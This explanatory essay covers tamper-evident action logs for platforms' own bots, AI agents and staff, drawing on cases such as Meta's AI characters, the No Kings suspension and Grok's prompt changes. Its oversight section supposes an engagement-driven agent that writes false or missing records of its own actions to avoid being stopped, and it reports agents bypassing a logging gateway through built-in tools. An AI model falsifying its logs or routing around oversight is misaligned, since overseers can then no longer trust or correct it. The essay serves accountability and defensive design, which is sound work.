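# Tamper-evident logs of a social platform's own automated accounts

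## Accounts that platforms run themselves, and what a log of their actions is for

A tamper-evident log is a record of events designed to let a checker detect any later change to it, though not to prevent one. On a social platform, such a log could record which of the company's own programs wrote a post, liked a photograph or sent a message. Users, courts and researchers would then have stronger evidence than the company's word when they ask who or what controlled an account.

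Platforms run many internal automated systems. The term covers any model, service, script or agent that a platform operates and that can act on the platform. An agent is an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of steps by itself. A platform-run account is an account whose actions come from the platform's own systems or staff. Some of these accounts carry a label. An undeclared account is one that the company presents as an ordinary user's.

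### What the systems do

The best-known platform-run accounts were Meta's AI characters on Facebook and Instagram. Meta introduced them in September 2023 and had closed most of them by summer 2024, according to Ammon News' *Meta is killing off its own AI-powered Instagram and Facebook profiles*, a reprint of a Guardian report. They had biographies and profile pictures, posted AI-generated images and chatted with users. Two of them, "Liv" and "Brian", were labelled "AI managed by Meta", as the screenshot in PetaPixel's *Meta Purges AI-Generated Facebook and Instagram Accounts Amid Backlash* (2025) shows.

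Hardly anyone paid attention to Meta's AI characters until Connor Hayes, a Meta vice-president, told the Financial Times around the end of 2024 that he expected AI characters to exist on the company's platforms much as ordinary accounts do. Users then searched for them and found profiles remaining from the 2023 launch. 404 Media's *Meta's AI Profiles Are Indistinguishable From Terrible Spam That Took Over Facebook* pointed out that these profiles had posted nothing since April 2024, though they still answered in chat. Users also found that they could not block, restrict or report them. Meta called the blocking failure a bug and removed the accounts in January 2025. Axios' *Meta deletes 2023 AI-generated profiles after uproar* put the number removed at 28. That is hard to reconcile with the other two reports, which both say many of the characters were gone well before then, and 28 is probably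 the total number of characters launched in 2023.

Although these accounts were declared, outsiders learned very little about them. Some journalists asked the characters who had made them, and Ma (2025) collected the answers in *Meta AI accounts turn on the company that created them*. In a chat with the Washington Post columnist Karen Attiah, Liv described its makers as ten white men, one white woman and one Asian man, and itself as Black and queer. It had told a white friend of Attiah's that it was Italian American. Brian gave CNN's Allison Morrow one story of its origin, then retracted it and gave another. Morrow asked Meta whether any of this was credible and got no reply. A language model can produce plausible but false text about its own origins, so an account's description of itself is no evidence of which system runs it.

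The 2023 characters are gone, but both Meta and X have software that replies to people in late 2026. Creators on Instagram can set up AI copies of themselves. According to 24.KG's Russian-language report *Без вашего уведомления. Нейросеть от Meta научилась копировать лица из Instagram*, the copies can answer followers in private chats and in the comments under posts, and AI profiles carry a label. These copies fit awkwardly into the definitions above because the account belongs to the creator but the model belongs to Meta. On X, the chatbot Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions that users ask it in public. Colorado Pols, a political blog, quotes an NBC10 Boston report that someone asked Grok to verify footage of a protest in Boston, and that Grok wrongly dated the footage to 2017 and later corrected itself. A log would need separate entries for the error and the correction.

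Other internal systems act on what users have written. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that by June 2026 large language models had taken over about half of Meta's review requests from human reviewers, and that Meta aimed to automate 90% or more in some categories of violation by the end of the year. During Brazil's presidential election that autumn, President Lula's campaign complained that Meta's automatic translation had turned comments calling his opponent a "future prisoner" into comments calling the opponent a future president. The mistranslations appeared under the names of users who had not written those words.

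MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label* (2026) reported in September that Instagram would restrict the reach of user profiles that feature AI-generated people but carry no label. Meta can at least try to enforce this rule because it sees what every account does, but nobody outside the company can see everything that Meta's own accounts do.

### The No Kings suspension

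On 17 October 2026 Meta suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings Coalition, a group that organises protests against President Trump, during a national day of events to encourage early voting. The account vanished at about 1:30 pm Eastern time and became visible again at 3:03 pm, and its administrators regained access at 5:41 pm, according to the timeline in the coalition's letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (No Kings Coalition, 2026).

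This was an enforcement action, in which no platform-run account wrote, liked or followed anything. An action record is one log entry that describes one post, edit, deletion, like, follow or message and what produced it, so it would not cover this case unless the platform widened the log to include decisions against users. But the case shows what happens when a company explains the behaviour of its own automation and nobody else can inspect it.

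Meta gave two explanations in two days. On the 17th its vice-president of communications, Andy Stone, said that unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting had set off the company's automated systems. On the 18th he said that the spike was mainly in the account's "reading", and that a tool built on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had been going through profiles, posts and hashtags at roughly four times the normal rate, in bursts that looked like bot traffic. He added that an automated re-review had found the mistake about an hour later. Stone did not say which Claude tool it was or who was operating it, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension*.

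Outsiders can test the explanation about posting more fully than the one about reading. Posts are public, so anyone can count them. The coalition did, and replied that it had posted "only a handful of times" in the previous 24 hours, as quoted in The New Republic's *Meta Defends Blocking No Kings’ Instagram in the Middle of Event*. Reading leaves no public trace, and the only record of it is on Meta's servers.

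Meta's second explanation may well be right. The coalition's social media team later said it had used Claude to search for keywords and hashtags, according to UA.News' *No Kings says Meta does not plan to change policy*, which summarises a report by Ars Technica. Ars Technica also found no evidence that the Trump administration had asked for the suspension or that Meta's staff had acted for political reasons. And engineers often revise a first diagnosis after a night's work. But the coalition could confirm only its own use of Claude. Stone's statement is the only evidence for the fourfold rise, the rule it triggered, the automated re-review and the absence of human involvement.

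Five senators asked Meta whether a human or an automated process had made the decision, according to IANS's *US Senators press Meta over No Kings lackout* (2026). Their letter also asked why Meta's cross-check programme, which can guarantee human review before the company acts against certain important accounts, had not covered this one, according to The New Republic's *Van Hollen Demands Answers From Zuckerberg Over No Kings Accounts*. Fourteen state attorneys general asked in a letter of their own whether Meta would release "the enforcement logs", and to what extent AI agents build, monitor or administer the systems that Stone had blamed.

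If Meta had released them, the coalition would have received an export from a private database, days after the event, from the company whose conduct was in question. An ordinary log does not help much in a dispute with the people who keep it, because the coalition could not have told whether the entry for 1:30 pm was the one that Meta's software wrote at that time.

### Hashes, signatures and append-only logs

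Cryptography can close part of that gap with a few basic tools. One is the hash, a short fixed-length fingerprint of data. The widely used hash function SHA-256 turns the word "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one. Someone who keeps only a file's hash can therefore check years later whether the file has changed, whatever its size.

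The holder of a private key can use it to compute a digital signature for a piece of data, and anyone can check that signature with the matching public key. If Meta signed the line "rate rule suspended this account at 13:30" and somebody then changed 13:30 to 13:50, the check would fail. A valid signature shows that the key holder signed those exact words. The words may still be false, and the holder can sign a different version the next day.

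An append-only log is one whose keepers may add entries but may not change or remove existing ones. Bookkeepers correct a wrong payment in this way, by entering a second one that reverses it and leaving the first in place. On a platform, deleting a post would add a deletion entry and leave the post's original entry in the log. By itself, though, "append-only" is just a rule, and a database administrator with the right password can break it.

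A platform cannot credibly promise that a log on its own machines is tamper-proof, meaning that nobody could alter it, because whoever controls a computer can rewrite its disk. A tamper-evident log can still be altered, but others can detect the change, just as a broken foil seal under a jar's lid shows the next buyer that someone has opened it.

A tamper-evident log reveals an edit only if someone checks the log and has a reliable record to compare it with. For example, Meta could have hashed its enforcement log at midnight on 17 October and given the 64-character hash to a newspaper. If someone at Meta had then edited any of those entries on the 18th, the log's hash would no longer have matched the newspaper's copy. If Meta had kept the hash to itself, the same person could have edited the entry, computed a new hash and presented a log and hash that matched.

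### Who might want a false record

How much protection a log needs depends on who might tamper with it, and an outside intruder is the easiest case. Over the last weekend of May 2026, attackers briefly defaced the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and of the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force with pro-Iranian images and messages. Instructions for tricking Meta's AI support assistant into resetting passwords were circulating on Telegram, according to Krebs on Security's *Hackers Used Meta’s AI Support Bot to Seize Instagram Accounts* (2026). Such an intruder would benefit from erasing the log entry for the reset, which shows how they got in, or from altering the entry for the post so that the account's owner seems to have published it. But a stolen password for one account gives no access to the log, and an intruder who did reach the log still could not change a hash stored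 elsewhere.

Employees with administrative tools can act through other people's accounts without breaking in, as Reddit's chief executive did in 2016 when he altered users' comments about him. An employee who could also edit the log could pass off such an action as the user's own or as a software fault. They could also give whatever answer they liked to the senators' question about No Kings, which was whether a human or a machine had made the decision.

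An automated agent may itself produce a false record. Suppose a company gives an agent a few hundred accounts and tells it only to raise engagement, meaning likes, replies and time spent on the platform. Posts that seem to come from real people draw more replies. If the agent also writes its own action records, an accurate record might lead staff to stop it from posing as real people, while a missing record, or one that credits the post to an ordinary user, would let it continue and raise engagement further. An agent with a target and access to the log could do this without malice. None of the Meta cases above involved anything like it. For now, a more likely failure is that a model asked to describe its own action gets it wrong, much as Liv and Brian gave conflicting accounts of their origins.

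The company has the most to gain from tampering with the log and the best means of doing it. It could pass off its own bots' activity as interest from real users and charge for it, as the dating site Ashley Madison did with bots that posed as women. It could also blame a technical error for a manager's decision, or show a regulator a clean history it wrote the week before. The company owns the servers, employs the engineers and, in the simplest design, holds the signing keys, so a safeguard that stops the other three parties may not stop the company.

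An honest company also needs a log that can expose dishonesty, because no other kind could clear it. Even if everything Stone said was true, Meta had no way to prove it, and it spent the weeks before the midterm elections under suspicion.

### Altered, missing or false from the start

Anyone who relies on a log has to settle three separate matters, and a good answer to one does little for the others.

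A record has integrity if nobody has altered it since it was written, and this is the property cryptography is best at checking. If the entry for the No Kings suspension had given the posting rate as its trigger on Saturday and the reading rate on Sunday, a hash stored outside Meta on Saturday night would have exposed the edit.

Hashing cannot ensure that a log is complete, meaning that it records every action of the relevant kind. If an employee suspends an account through an old tool that writes no entry, the log remains intact and passes every check. The problem is worst when a company has to prove that something never happened. On 19 October Brazil's Superior Electoral Court gave Meta 24 hours to prove that it had restricted neither presidential candidate. Wallace reports that Meta denied unequal treatment, blamed technical errors and listed 17 measures in its filing, including human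 review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts. The electoral prosecutor's office was not satisfied and argued that the errors had varied by candidate. A list of precautions cannot show that no restriction took place, and a log could do so only if the court had grounds to believe that every restriction leaves an entry.

A log may be unaltered and have no gaps, yet contain entries that were false when the system wrote them. An entry may name the wrong model as the author of a post, or say "automated rule" where an employee pressed a button. Hashes cannot reveal such errors, because a false entry also has a valid hash. Only evidence from outside the log can, such as a separate record of the same action made by a system that the author of the entry does not control.

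## What each record must contain

An accurate, unaltered entry can still fail to settle a dispute because it leaves out the disputed fact. Suppose a user complains that a platform's assistant defamed her, and the log reads "posted by the assistant account at 14:02". She already knew which account published the post. She still cannot tell whether a language model or a member of staff wrote it or, if it was a model, which one and on what instructions.

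On 8 July 2025, Grok's account on X praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". A few days later the same account posted an apology, according to iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). xAI's staff presumably wrote the apology, since it describes an internal investigation. A record that identifies only the account would not show whether the model or a staff member wrote a post.

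An assistant account can have many more sources than that. A company might send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large model, try out a new model on a tenth of the traffic, and let its marketing team schedule announcements through the same account. If false replies began to appear, nobody could tell from a log that recorded only the account name whether the new model had produced them.

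### What the account did

An action record needs about a dozen fields, starting with the type of action and its target, which is the post, account or person acted on. An advertiser who suspects that the platform's own bots liked its adverts needs the target of every like, because a total of 500 likes for the morning would not show whether any were on its adverts.

A content hash lets anyone check disputed wording. If a user has a screenshot of an offensive reply and the company calls it a forgery, anyone can type out the text, hash it and compare the result with the log. Images are harder to check because platforms usually compress them again before showing them, which changes the hash. The entry should therefore hold the hashes of both the model's original file and the compressed version. Short private messages need salted hashes, which mix in a secret random value, because an outsider could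 otherwise hash likely messages until one matched.

An edit entry must include the hashes of the old and new text. If an assistant gives the wrong date for an election and its operator corrects the post forty minutes later, a log that held only the current version would let the company claim that the date had always been right. A deletion entry should identify the post and whatever removed it, and include the hash of the post's last version. Readers can then distinguish a post that a safety filter removed after two seconds from one that a manager removed after a journalist called.

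When a bot likes a post, the log entry should include a hash of the post as it stood at that time, because its author can edit it later. Otherwise, someone could wait for a platform's bot to like a photograph of a dog, edit the post into an advert for a fake investment scheme, and present the like as an endorsement. Withdrawing a like is a separate action and needs its own entry.

### What users saw

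One service can run hundreds of accounts, so the entry also has to identify the account that users saw. It should give both the permanent account number and the name displayed at the time, because names and profile pictures change. A man who learns that a stranger called "Nina" was software can then ask for the account's entries even if the platform has since renamed it.

The entry should also give the label that went with the action, such as the "AI managed by Meta" on Liv's and Brian's profiles. Otherwise, a company that added a label only after complaints began could say it had been there from the start. The platform can vouch only for the label its server sent, since an old version of the phone app might not display it. Likes are a difficult case because labels usually appear on the profile or the post, and a notification about a like may show only a name and picture.

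### What produced the action

The service identity is the name of the program that sent the request, and it shows which team's system was responsible. The model's name is not enough, because several services often use the same model. After the July incident, X froze Grok's public account, but users could still talk to the chatbot privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. A log entry that gave only the model's name would not distinguish the public replies from the private chats.

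Each record should give the exact build of the model, because one product name can cover several builds that behave differently. If users complain that an assistant became ruder in September, the records show whether the platform reported a change of build. They don't prove that the reported build actually ran, which is harder to establish.

Each record must identify the model's configuration as well as its version, because both affect the model's behaviour. The most important part of the configuration is the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before the user's input. The configuration also includes the list of tools the model may use and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is. A hash of the configuration in every record shows when it changed, even if the company keeps the contents secret.

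### What had changed inside Grok

Grok went wrong twice within two months in 2025, and xAI blamed Grok's instructions both times. In May it repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the Grok bot's prompt on X at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

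xAI said that whoever made the change had got round its review process for prompts, but it did not say who that was, as Neowin (2025) pointed out. It had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025). The part of the statement that deals with tracing the fault offers only "a thorough investigation". xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

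If every action record had included a configuration hash, the investigation would have had an obvious starting point. The hash would have changed at about 3:15, and anyone with the log could have listed every reply that Grok wrote under the new one. The hash alone would not have shown what the new instruction was or who added it, so xAI would also have needed to keep the text of every version and a separate entry for each change, identifying who made it and who approved it.

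Two changes in July were possible causes. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI updated Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. That directive looked like the cause, and NPR reported on 9 July that xAI had removed it the day before.

xAI's own explanation, a few days later, was different. It said that at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July an update to a code path "upstream" of the bot had added a set of old instructions, which affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the passage. The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 pm the next day, and xAI said that it had nothing to do with the underlying language model.

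xAI said that it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and found the cause through ablations, which means taking out or changing one instruction at a time and comparing the results. The lines it blamed told Grok to tell it like it is without fear of offending the politically correct, to match the tone and language of the post it was answering, and to reply "just like a human". On this account Grok had copied the extremism of the posts around it.

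Anyone following the GitHub page could see the weekend change, but presumably not the old instructions, because other code inserted them later. A hash of the published file would therefore have changed at the weekend but not at 11 pm on 7 July. The hash has to cover the final instructions sent to the model, including anything other programs added.

The entry needs one hash for the standing instructions and settings and another for the context, meaning the posts and search results that came with them. Each reply answers a different post, so a single hash of the whole input would be different every time, and nobody could use it to group the replies written under one configuration. The context hash would matter in a case like July's, when the company said the model had echoed what it read.

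xAI's explanation is plausible, and ablation is a sensible way to find a faulty instruction. But xAI ran the experiments itself, and the weekend change may have contributed as well. If an outside body had held action records with both hashes, it could have counted the antisemitic replies before and after 11 pm and settled how much each change had done.

### Who asked for it, who allowed it and when

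The trigger is the event that made the system act: a user's mention, a schedule, a command from an employee or a message from another program. Companies often say that users provoked a chatbot into saying something awful, and the trigger shows whether anyone had spoken to it.

If one agent gives work to another, the second agent's entry should identify the parent agent and point to the entry that records the request. For example, an agent that plans a campaign might instruct twenty smaller programs to like posts by new users. Without those pointers, an investigator could find all twenty programs but might never trace the likes back to the planner.

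Each record must include the instruction or policy in force, meaning the version of the company's rules that applied to the action. This policy is what the company had decided the system should do, and it can differ from the system prompt the model received. In May, according to xAI, a new system prompt violated the company's internal policies. A log with both the prompt and the policy would let an outsider tell whether a system broke the company's rules or followed bad ones.

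A human approver's name is useful only if the log shows exactly what that person approved. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case in which a firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked a confirmation in the chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of a permission for it. Zhao concludes that this email contradicts the firm's claim, provided that the server's log is complete. On a social platform, each approval record should identify the target and the content hash, or state that the approval covers a whole batch. The entry should also say if an employee wrote the post or pressed the button, which is what the senators asked about No Kings.

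The time should be in UTC. xAI's May statement gives "3:15 AM PST", but California was on daylight saving time that day, so 3:15 PST was 4:15 local time. xAI probably meant 3:15 local time, but the ambiguity leaves an hour of doubt for anyone trying to match replies to the change. The entry also needs a sequence number, because two actions can happen in the same millisecond. If entry 1043 follows entry 1041, somebody has to explain what happened to 1042, though an action that was never logged leaves no such gap.

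### A reply and a like, written out

Harbour is an invented platform with an AI assistant and a programme that likes new users' first posts. Its log might contain these two entries, with the hashes shortened.

| Field | Automated reply | Automated like |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence number | 48210377 | 48210391 |
| Time (UTC) | 2026-10-06 14:02:11.482 | 2026-10-06 14:02:12.067 |
| Action | Reply, creating post 77204 | Like |
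| Target | Post 77198, by a user | Post 55031, by a new user |
| Content hash | b81e…40, the text of the reply | 6d07…f9, the liked post as it then stood |
| Account shown | 1002, "Harbour Assistant" | 8841, "Nina Walks" |
| Label sent | "AI assistant", beside the name | None with the like; "Run by Harbour" on the profile |
| Service | public-replies | new-user-welcome |
| Model | harbour-large, build 4.2.118 | None (fixed script, version 31) |
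| Configuration hash | 3fa2…9b | e450…17 |
| Context hash | 77c9…d3, the thread and two search results | c01b…8e, a list of new users' first posts |
| Trigger | A user mentioned the account in post 77198 | Hourly schedule |
| Parent agent | None | campaign-planner, entry 48209900 |
| Policy in force | Public replies, version 12 | Welcome campaign, version 3: one like per new user |
| Human approver | None required | Staff member S-417, for the whole campaign, entry 48195512 |

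The entry for the like is as long as the one for the reply, even though a like is a smaller act. The new user sees only that someone called Nina liked her first photograph. The entry records that a script sent the like, a planning agent had requested it, and an employee had approved the campaign without seeing the photograph. It also records that the user would have had to open Nina's profile to learn that Harbour ran the account.

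A field that does not apply contains "none" rather than a blank, so that readers can tell an action that had no parent agent from one whose parent the software failed to record. In practice, the logging system would also add a signature and the hash of the previous entry, which protect the record but do not describe the action.

### Trading algorithms already carry identifiers

Financial firms in the European Union have had to keep records of this kind since January 2018 under MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, and its companion regulation. Two sets of technical rules apply: RTS 22 covers the reports on completed trades that investment firms send to regulators, and RTS 24 covers the records that trading venues keep of orders, including orders cancelled before any trade took place.

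Both have one field for the person or algorithm inside the firm that made the investment decision and another for the person or algorithm that carried it out. If one program decides to buy a million shares and a second splits the purchase into hundreds of small orders, the records identify both programs. RTS 22 also requires the firm to give each algorithm a designation unique to its code or trading strategy, use it consistently and never reuse it for another algorithm.

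A social platform could copy the RTS 22 identifiers almost directly, with one for the agent that decided on a post and another for the service that published it. Trading algorithms can place thousands of orders a second and still be identified this way, which weakens the objection that automated systems act too fast or in too great numbers for anyone to name the one responsible. But the identifier is a code that the firm assigns, not a hash of the software and its settings, so it might not have changed when the old instructions reached Grok. And when several people or programs help execute a trade, RTS 22 lets the firm name the one primarily responsible, using criteria the firm set in advance. In a dispute about a social post, people may want to know how responsibility was shared.

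### Draft formats for AI agents

No comparable rule exists for social posts, but several people have proposed record formats for AI agents in general. The most detailed of those considered here is the Agent Flight Recorder, from Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*. Each of its records has eight parts:

- the action that the model proposed
- the rules that checked it, with their verdicts and version
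- any human approval, including what the approver saw
- the command that actually ran
- its effects
- the sources and tool outputs that the agent had used
- hashes of the agent's code and tools
- the agent that delegated the work

The schema records the proposed action and the executed command separately, which would help if a model suggested one reply and a filter rewrote it before publication. It deliberately omits the model's reasoning, partly because that reasoning varies between providers and versions. The omission matters little here because Liv and Brian were so unreliable when describing themselves.

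Bindschaedler and colleagues also tested whether separate fields help investigators by comparing the precision of structured queries and plain text search. Precision is the share of returned results that are relevant. Structured queries scored 1.0 for both rule checks and delegations, while text search scored 0.013 and 0.077. The workloads were synthetic, and a query on a field called "delegation" was almost certain to find delegations, so the test mostly confirms that free text is a poor way to keep records. The full system added 512 bytes per event. A billion automated likes a day would therefore add about half a terabyte of data daily, which a large company could easily store.

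The other two formats come from Internet-Drafts, working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a record with twelve mandatory fields, including the agent's identifier and version, the type of action, its outcome and whether the software wrote the record before or after acting. The model's name is optional. A hash of the configuration is recommended but not required, and only for the first record of a session, so the log would show a change made during the session only if a separate entry recorded it.

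The third is a list of minimum audit fields in a draft about how AI agents identify themselves and get permission to act. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, use the name AIMS, for Agent Identity Management System, for the functions that manage an agent's identity and permissions. An audit event must include:

- the agent's verified identifier
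- the user or system it acts for, if any
- the resource or tool it uses
- the action requested and whether the system allowed it
- the time and an identifier that links related events
- any assessment of the agent's security that affected the decision
- any later withdrawal of permission, with its cause

Zhao found that this list includes the action but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. On a social platform, an entry could meet the minimum by recording that the welcome service used the "like" function with permission, without identifying the post.

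| Needed for a social post | Agent Flight Recorder | Agent Audit Trail | AIMS minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target of the action | Yes, in the exact command | Only inside a hash of the command's details | Resource or tool, but no recipient |
| Account shown to users | No field | No field | No field |
| Label displayed | No field | No field | No field |
| Model version | No field; hashes of code and tools | Optional | No field |
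| System prompt and settings | No field | Recommended once per session | Only if part of a security assessment |
| Policy in force | Yes, with version | Optional | The decision, but no policy version |
| Human approver | Yes | Optional, for human overrides | No separate field |

None of the three formats has a field for the account that users saw or for the label. Leaving these out is reasonable for an agent that deletes files or sends invoices under its operator's name, but an outsider would need both fields to show that a platform had passed off software as a person. The Agent Audit Trail also has no separate types for likes, follows and deletions, which would all be "tool calls". Its "tombstones" stand in for log records that a company has to erase, not for deleted posts. A platform could add the missing fields to any of these formats, but it could also leave them out and still truthfully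 say that it followed the format.

Following an Internet-Draft also means following a provisional document. A draft expires after six months at most, and the IETF's standard notice has readers cite it only as "work in progress". The IETF's page for the first version of *Agent Audit Trail*, from March 2026, lists it as an individual document that is not in the organisation's publication process. The "Standards Track" label on its cover refers to the status Sharif hopes it will get.

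The text by Kasselman and colleagues has got further. An IETF working group on the identity of software services had adopted it and replaced it with its own draft by September, though that draft is still not a standard. *WIMSE Authorization Evidence* (2026), another draft, points out that the July text lists what an audit record must cover but leaves its format to whoever builds the system.

Zhao notes that a "MUST" in an Internet-Draft does not create a legal duty. Sharif presents the Agent Audit Trail as a way to meet the EU AI Act's logging rules for high-risk systems. The proposal's August revision still gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Act applies in full, but the logging duties now start in December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others. The Act also does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

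### One entry, one sequence of bytes

Two people can hold the same entry and compute different hashes for it, because a hash is computed from bytes and the same information can be written as different bytes. In JSON, a common text format for data, a program might write a like as {"action":"like","target":"55031"} or as {"target":"55031","action":"like"}. Any program would read the two as the same, but their SHA-256 hashes are unrelated. Adding a space after a colon also produces an unrelated hash.

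Canonical serialization is a set of rules that gives each entry exactly one form as bytes. Without it, an honest platform could fail a check because its database had reordered the fields, and a dishonest one could change an entry and blame the mismatch on formatting. Sharif requires RFC 8785, a published scheme for JSON that sorts the field names, removes spaces and fixes how numbers are written. Bindschaedler and colleagues use CBOR, a compact binary format, with rules that also give each entry a single form.

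Sahu (2026), in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, another Internet-Draft, warns that programs format decimal numbers differently and may sort field names differently when the names contain certain characters, including most emoji. It is safer to keep field names in plain English letters and to store decimals, such as a temperature of 0.7, as text.

Accented letters are also a problem, because Unicode, the standard way of encoding text, allows "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent. The two look identical on screen but have different hashes. CBOR's deterministic rules leave text unchanged, as does RFC 8785, although Bindschaedler and colleagues list this among the problems that CBOR eliminates. The platform therefore has to keep the exact bytes it hashed for each post.

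Sahu avoids part of the problem by linking each entry to the exact bytes of the one before, so a checker can test the link without rebuilding anything. This means nobody may reformat the log. The signature, however, covers only a fixed list of fields. If a platform added "label displayed" as an extra top-level field, the next entry's link would cover it, but the entry's own signature would not. The label should be signed because it could matter in a dispute about whether the company had disclosed a bot, so it should go among the action's details, which the signature covers.

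Finally, the platform should publish a definition of every field and record which version of the definitions each entry follows. "Account", for example, could mean the account that acted or the one that received the action. A journalist once misread fields in Ashley Madison's database and drew the wrong conclusion about who was using the site.

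## Where the record is written, and how actions miss it

Even if Harbour's managers want an accurate log and none of their staff or software is trying to deceive them, the log can miss actions, because the logging program can record only what passes through it. Harbour's engineers therefore have to choose where on a post's route to put that program.

### One reply on its way to the feed

A user asks Harbour Assistant when the last ferry leaves. The model drafts a reply containing the time and the ferry company's phone number. The agent software, which connects the model to Harbour's other systems, sends the draft to the posting service. The posting service checks that the assistant is allowed to reply, runs a filter that removes phone numbers, and writes the result to the database as post 77204. Other programs then copy the reply into feeds and search results and notify the user.

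A logger in the agent software can record the most about why the agent wrote the reply, including the model's build, its instructions, the search results and any earlier drafts. But its copy of the text still contains the phone number, and it can confirm only that the agent sent the draft to the posting service and what response it received. If an employee posts by hand from the same account, the agent's log will have no record of the post.

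A logger in the posting service records the final wording, the account, the label, and the program or person that sent the request. If every action must pass through the service before taking effect, the service is called a gateway. Its log lacks the prompt and the model's build unless the agent supplies them, and the gateway usually cannot verify them.

A gateway can't check or log actions that don't pass through it. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that approves or refuses AI agents' actions and logs each decision. In tests, two agent programs still had their built-in tools for running commands and using the web, and the model acted through those tools without ever going through the gateway. Kodathala's remedy is to disable the overlapping tools and keep passwords on the gateway's side. At Harbour, that would mean no agent, script or office tool had a login that could change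 the posts database directly.

A logger in the database captures every stored change, whichever program made it. Developers can build one with a trigger, a small routine that the database runs whenever a row changes. But the database usually has little information about where a change came from. If the posting service uses a single login for everything, a bot's reply and a user's photo reach the database in the same way. Reading changes no rows, so the log would also have missed the rapid reading that Meta blamed for the No Kings suspension.

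Finally, a logger in the feed system can record what the server sent to each person, including the label. This takes a lot of space, since a post shown to a million people needs a million entries, but it captures some text that exists nowhere else. For example, if Meta's software translated Brazilian comments as readers opened them, without saving the translations as edits, the stored comments would have kept their original words.

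| What happened | Agent log | Gateway log | Database log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter in the gateway rejected the model's draft | Draft and prompt | Draft and refusal | Nothing |
| The assistant's reply appeared | Draft and prompt | Final text and calling service | Final text |
| An employee posted from the assistant's account through the gateway | Nothing | Final text and employee's login | Final text |
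| An old script wrote a like straight to the database | Nothing | Nothing | The like and the script's login |
| An agent read 10,000 profiles | Its requests | Its requests, if reads pass through the gateway | Nothing |

The gateway is the best place for the main record because it has the final text and can refuse any automated post that arrives without a model version or a trigger. The database log contains less detail but is harder to bypass, so it is a good check on the gateway.

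### Reddit's invisible edits

In November 2016 Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, changed users' comments without leaving the mark that normally shows an edit. On the 23rd, Reddit had banned r/Pizzagate, a forum for a conspiracy theory that accused Hillary Clinton's staff of child trafficking. The forum had gained twenty thousand subscribers in fifteen days, according to *Reddit and the Struggle to Detoxify the Internet* (Marantz, 2018). Reddit said it banned the forum because members kept publishing people's phone numbers and addresses. Some members regrouped on r/The_Donald, a forum for Trump supporters, where users swore at Huffman by his username, "spez", and called him a paedophile.

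Huffman replaced his username in the abusive comments with the names of the forum's moderators, so that users appeared to be swearing at their own leaders. In an admission quoted in *Reddit CEO Apologizes for Editing Critical Comments Amid Pizzagate* (Yeung, 2016), he said he had done it "for about an hour". *Reddit's CEO regrets trolling Trump supporters by secretly editing their posts* (The Philadelphia Inquirer) reports that he meant it as a joke and planned to put everything back after a few hours, and that the edits broke Reddit's rules for employees.

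Reddit normally shows an asterisk after the time of an edited comment. The journalist Amelia Tait noted that none appeared on the comments Reddit's CEO edited, in a report excerpted in *Reddit’s CEO Edited User Comments* (2016). She pointed out that a Reddit user had gone to court over his comments two months earlier, so an invisible edit could cause someone trouble.

Business Insider's *The CEO of Reddit confessed to modifying posts from Trump supporters* reports that forum members noticed the changes that afternoon and accused Reddit's leadership, and that Huffman then confessed. The edits were easy to notice because the comments were new and the people who wrote them were watching. If he had removed the word "not" from a three-year-old comment, probably nobody would have noticed.

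The Washington Times (2016) reported that Huffman first claimed he had not previously abused his access to edit comments. But Gizmodo Australia later reported that he had quietly changed a homophobic slur to "fog" in 2009 and had also corrected typos in thread titles on request. Correcting a title on request is harmless, and Huffman may not have counted the 2009 joke as abuse. Without a log they could inspect, users had no way to find out how many other edits he had made.

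Which logger would have caught Huffman depends on how he made the edits, and press reports differ on this. Bond's *Reddit CEO apologizes for altering Trump supporters’ posts* refers to moderator permissions, The Next Web's *Reddit CEO secretly tampered with comments from Donald Trump supporters* (2016) to admin access, and TechSpot to his privileges as an engineer. According to Gizmodo Australia, Huffman said that engineers with access to production data (the live site's data) could edit comments. This suggests, but does not prove, that he changed the database directly.

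If he edited the database directly, an agent log would have been empty because no agent took part, and a gateway log would have missed the edits because they bypassed the posting service. The code that adds the asterisk was presumably part of the normal editing route too, which would explain why no asterisk appeared. A database log would have recorded every edit. If he instead used an internal tool that sent its edits through a gateway, the gateway log would have recorded them as well.

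For each comment, the database log would have held one entry for the change and one for its reversal, each with hashes of the old and new text. Once Huffman had put the names back, comparing the live site with the previous day's backup would not have revealed the edits.

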